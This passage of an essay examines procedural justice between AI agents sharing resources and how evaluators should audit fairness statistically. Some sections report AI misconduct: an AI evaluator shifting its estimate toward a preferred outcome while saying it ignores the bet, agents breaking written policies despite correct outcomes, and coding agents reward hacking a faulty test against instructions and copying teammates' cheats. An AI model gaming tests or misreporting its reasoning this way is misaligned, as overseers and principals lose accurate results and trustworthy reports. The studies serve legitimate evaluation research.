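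The case against letting the result stand seems stronger if the lab authorised its agent only to schedule jobs. The result was not fair to the lab just because the toss was fair between the agents. The operator should restore the division of five hours each, provided it would have done the same if the lab had won. If the company has already used the hours in good faith, the lab may have to bear the loss, and its complaint is then against whoever gave the agent the power to make the deal.

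A principal can, however, consent to a procedure without seeing it. The lab could tell its agent to settle conflicts by any fair method, as long as it never risks more than one hour a week. That instruction would cover a toss for one hour, even if nobody at the lab learned how the toss worked, but not a toss for all ten. A blanket permission in terms of service that the lab accepted without reading might give the company a legal argument, but it would be weak evidence that the lab had agreed to stake the rest of its month on a coin toss.

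## What should an evaluator of AI agents measure?

Suppose an evaluator looks through a month of logs from a shared machine and finds that the lab got 9 of the 20 hours that both it and the company wanted. If the operator tossed a coin for each hour, that is about what we would expect. If a contract entitled the lab to half of the hours, the operator owes it one more. If each hour should have gone to the agent with the nearer deadline, the evaluator has to look up the deadlines to tell whether the hours were allocated correctly.

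So the evaluator has to know which kind of procedural justice applies before deciding what to measure.

| Kind | What to check | What a bad-looking outcome means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Whether the procedure was fair, the background conditions held and everyone complied | Possible evidence that one of these failed | A coin toss between two agents with equal claims to an hour |
| Perfect | Whether the assumptions of the proof hold | If it violates the criterion, a fault | Agents taking turns to pick slots, which guarantees envy-freeness up to one good |
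| Imperfect | How often errors happen, what causes them and who bears them | An error to count and, if possible, correct | An arbiter's rulings on refunds |
| Quasi-pure | Whether the outcome is within the limits, plus everything for a pure procedure | Outside the limits, a fault; inside them, only possible evidence | A draw for the spare hours after every agent gets its minimum of three |

If a perfect procedure produces even one result that fails its fairness criterion, an assumption was false or a rule was broken, and the evaluator should look for the cause. For example, if agents take turns picking slots and the result is not envy-free up to one good, two slots may have been valuable only together, or the operator may have skipped an agent's turn. Cut-and-choose is an exception, because a cutter left with a small share may have divided the goods unequally on purpose, hoping to get the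 better part.

Some errors are unavoidable with an imperfect procedure. The evaluator has to count them and record what caused each one and whom it harmed, because Monaghan's conditions rule out predictable failures and errors that fall mostly on one group. No outcome of a pure procedure is an error in itself, so a long run of wins for one agent, or a low procedural fairness score, is only a reason to investigate.

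### Three mistakes

Suppose the lab and the company toss a coin every Monday to decide who gets an hour, and the lab loses five weeks in a row. An evaluator has reason to check the coin, but the losses alone don't show that the operator treats the lab unfairly. Every toss gives one agent the whole hour, so an unequal result was certain each week, and a single loss wouldn't be a reason to check the coin. Five losses in a row can also happen by chance. If 20 pairs of agents toss fair coins for five weeks, on average slightly more than one pair will have the same loser every time.

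An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and pass a fallible procedure because everyone followed its rules. Suppose a marketplace requires its arbiter to read the delivery log before every ruling, and an audit of 1,000 rulings confirms that it did. But one courier's clock is an hour slow, so its late parcels are recorded as on time and the buyers lose. The clock will cause the same error every day until somebody compares the rulings with the facts, so Rawls's account of wrongful verdicts in properly conducted trials is too forgiving here. He attributes these miscarriages of justice to an unlucky combination of circumstances, not to human fault.

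An evaluator can also choose the criterion after seeing the results. If the company outbids the lab for an hour that the lab needed more, an evaluator can truthfully report either that the highest bidder won or that the neediest agent lost, depending on whether they like the result. Even an evaluator with no preference can go wrong this way, because ten independent tests on a fair lottery, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

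AI evaluators can also let a preferred outcome influence their estimates. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a bet on the answer would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the estimate had to be below 40 million for the good cause to receive the donation. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while saying that it was ignoring the bet.

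In another test, coding agents had to pick the best of four answers. One model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models, and the agents favoured the answers attributed to more capable ones. Telling the agents to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment removed this bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. An operator that uses an AI evaluator should therefore write down the criterion in advance and withhold anything the evaluator doesn't need, such as the names of the companies behind the bids.

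### How many draws does an audit need?

A single toss provides little evidence about whether a coin is biased. Suppose an evaluator thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60% of the time. Seeing one head should raise the evaluator's probability that the coin is biased from 50% to only about 55%.

To plan a larger test, the evaluator has to choose two error rates. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of accusing a fair coin (the 5% level) and to demand an 80% chance of catching the biased one (80% power). NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of draws. With p₀ for the fair probability and p₁ for the biased one, these error rates make it

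N ≥ ((1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

For p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.6, this is ((0.98 + 0.41) / 0.1)², or about 194 draws. The formula approximates whole numbers of heads with a smooth curve, and NIST's correction for this adds ten draws. With 204 draws, the evaluator can call the coin biased if either side comes up at least 117 times. A fair coin would do that about 4% of the time, and the 60% coin about 80% of the time.

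Smaller biases take far more draws to detect. A dozen draws are usually enough to detect a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, as some language models' simulated coins do. A coin that lands on one side 55% of the time takes about 780 draws, and one at 51% takes about 19,600.

If the operator holds one draw a day, 194 draws take more than six months. The evaluator can save time by running test draws, but they have to match the real ones. Zheng and colleagues found that when Kimi K2.5 picked random whole numbers from −10 to 10, its choices were nearly uniform in English but collapsed completely in Chinese, which an audit in English would have missed.

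The evaluator should also test whether earlier draws, or knowledge of the prompt, help to predict later ones. A coin that alternates between heads and tails would pass a test that only counts heads, even though each result can be predicted from the last.

An evaluator who checks the count after every draw and stops as soon as it looks suspicious will judge a fair coin to be unfair much more than 5% of the time. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes an alternative in which an imaginary sceptic bets against the system as the results come in. If her wealth passes a threshold set in advance, the evaluator concludes that the system is unfair.

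For example, suppose the evaluator starts with $1 and bets a fifth of her money on heads at each toss, at even odds. If the coin is fair, the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long she plays. If it lands heads 60% of the time, she reaches $20 after about 150 tosses on average. She can check her total after every toss and stop early if the bias is large.

If the coin fails the test, the evaluator has found a fault in the procedure, not in particular results. The bias affected every toss, including those that the disadvantaged agent won. The evaluator can't say which hours went to the wrong agent, because the agents had equal claims and neither was the right recipient of any particular hour.

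### Right results, broken rules

Benchmarks for AI agents often check only whether a task ended correctly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how much this misses on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy. They counted a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. GPT-5 judged the transcripts.

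| Model | Shop, outcome only | Shop, outcome and conduct | Airline, outcome only | Airline, outcome and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

In the shop, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on outcomes but lower when conduct is also counted. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs with perfect outcome scores.

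Scoring outcomes gives an evaluator some relevant information about an imperfect procedure, though some of the right answers may be luck. It doesn't help with a pure procedure, because the result is fair only if the participants followed the rules.

Cao and colleagues disqualify a run for any violation, however small, and suggest that later work should weigh violations by risk. For fairness between agents, the most useful test is whether the violation could have changed who got what. For example, reading a sealed bid aloud before the deadline could change who wins the auction.

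### Equal totals, different bargaining

Agents can also bargain very differently and reach similar totals, even if nobody breaks a rule. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three players traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. Each player proposed three trades. The other two accepted or rejected each proposal, and if both accepted, a random draw decided which of them made the trade.

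The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them according to their gains. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian program play from the same starting positions. The Bayesian program estimated the other players' values and updated its estimates after each response. Each group contained only one type of player. The table shows the results with three colours, and its last two columns cover only accepted trades.

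| Players | Share of best possible total gain | Proposer's average gain | Chips offered per chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The totals for people and GPT-4o are too close to tell apart statistically, but GPT-4o gave away far more chips for each one it received. In a group of copies, what one agent gives away another gains, so the total doesn't show this generosity. A principal whose agent is this generous could lose out against a tougher opponent, but the experiment didn't test mixed groups. Both language models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

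The total also can't show whether the trades were fair, since one player could have received all of it. Qian and colleagues describe people's roughly one-for-one trades as consistent with fairness norms, but trading equal numbers of chips can produce unequal gains. Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents each and red at 90, while the other values blue at 60 cents and red at 50. If the first player gives five blue chips for five red ones, the first gains $3.50 and the second gains 50 cents.

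Qian and colleagues recommend measuring results, conduct, and whether an agent's strategy suits the person it represents. Which of these matter for fairness depends on whether we treat the negotiation as pure or imperfect procedural justice. The evaluator should look for threats and deception in the pure case, and in the imperfect case also needs to measure each side's gain and compare it with a standard.

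In either case, the evaluator should examine what the agents did rather than rely on what they said they would do. The strategies people described in this experiment did not correlate with their performance, and bidders' stated plans in auctions did not track their bids.

### Testing agents together

An agent may follow the rules on its own but not in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, stop and report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

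When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Agents copied the cheat partly because it had been accepted. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. The share may have stayed high because the record also showed the agents a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

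A careless instruction could lead agents to cheat even without an example of cheating. When agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such instruction.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no labels on any submission. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes another case of cheating spreading through a shared library of accepted work.

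Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The evidence is also narrow, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, every task was a programming problem, and about four fifths of the 20,111 agents ran the same model.

Even so, an evaluator who had tested GPT-5.6 Luna only on its own would have badly overestimated its compliance in a team. Similarly, an agent that bids honestly in isolation might join a bidding ring after seeing one succeed. Evaluators should test compliance in the group, both with a clean record and with a record that contains a violation the operator accepted. They should also check the operator's compliance, because an automated check approved the cheats and so encouraged more of them.

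Testing in groups also affects the sample size, because the calculation for the coin assumes independent draws, and agents that copy one another are not independent. By the formula for effective votes, 256 agents whose violations have an average correlation of 0.1 give only as much information as about ten independent agents. Many separate small groups are therefore better than one large one.

### Mixed cases

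Many real procedures combine several kinds. Suppose an operator reserves three hours a day for each of four agents and auctions the other twelve. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Name each criterion before looking at the results. Here, every agent should get at least three hours, and each auctioned hour should go to the agent that values it most. There is no separate criterion for the price.
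2. Record where each criterion comes from. The minimum is in the principals' contracts, but the operator alone decided that the other hours should go to whoever values them most.
3. Establish who may contest it. All four principals may, in person or through their agents, because they bear the results.
4. Classify each part. The minimum is a case of perfect procedural justice, and so is the choice of winner, provided the auction is strategy-proof and the agents bid well enough. The price is pure, provided the bidders compete.
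5. Measure each part by its own rule. No agent should ever get less than three hours. For the winners, the evaluator counts how often the wrong agent won, how much value that lost and whose agents missed out. For the price, the evaluator looks for agreements between bidders and tests the agents together.

The order matters because the classification depends on the criterion. Rawls similarly writes that designing a constitution is not a well-posed problem without an independent standard for the outcome.

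Suppose the lab disputes the second criterion and argues that the auctioned hours should go to whoever needs them most. By that standard, the auction is fallible, and the evaluator has to find out how often the neediest agent lost. The auction might pick the right winner 97% of the time by value but only 70% by need. If the lab and the operator can't agree on the criterion, the evaluator should report both figures. By reporting only the first, the evaluator would side with the operator without considering the lab's argument.
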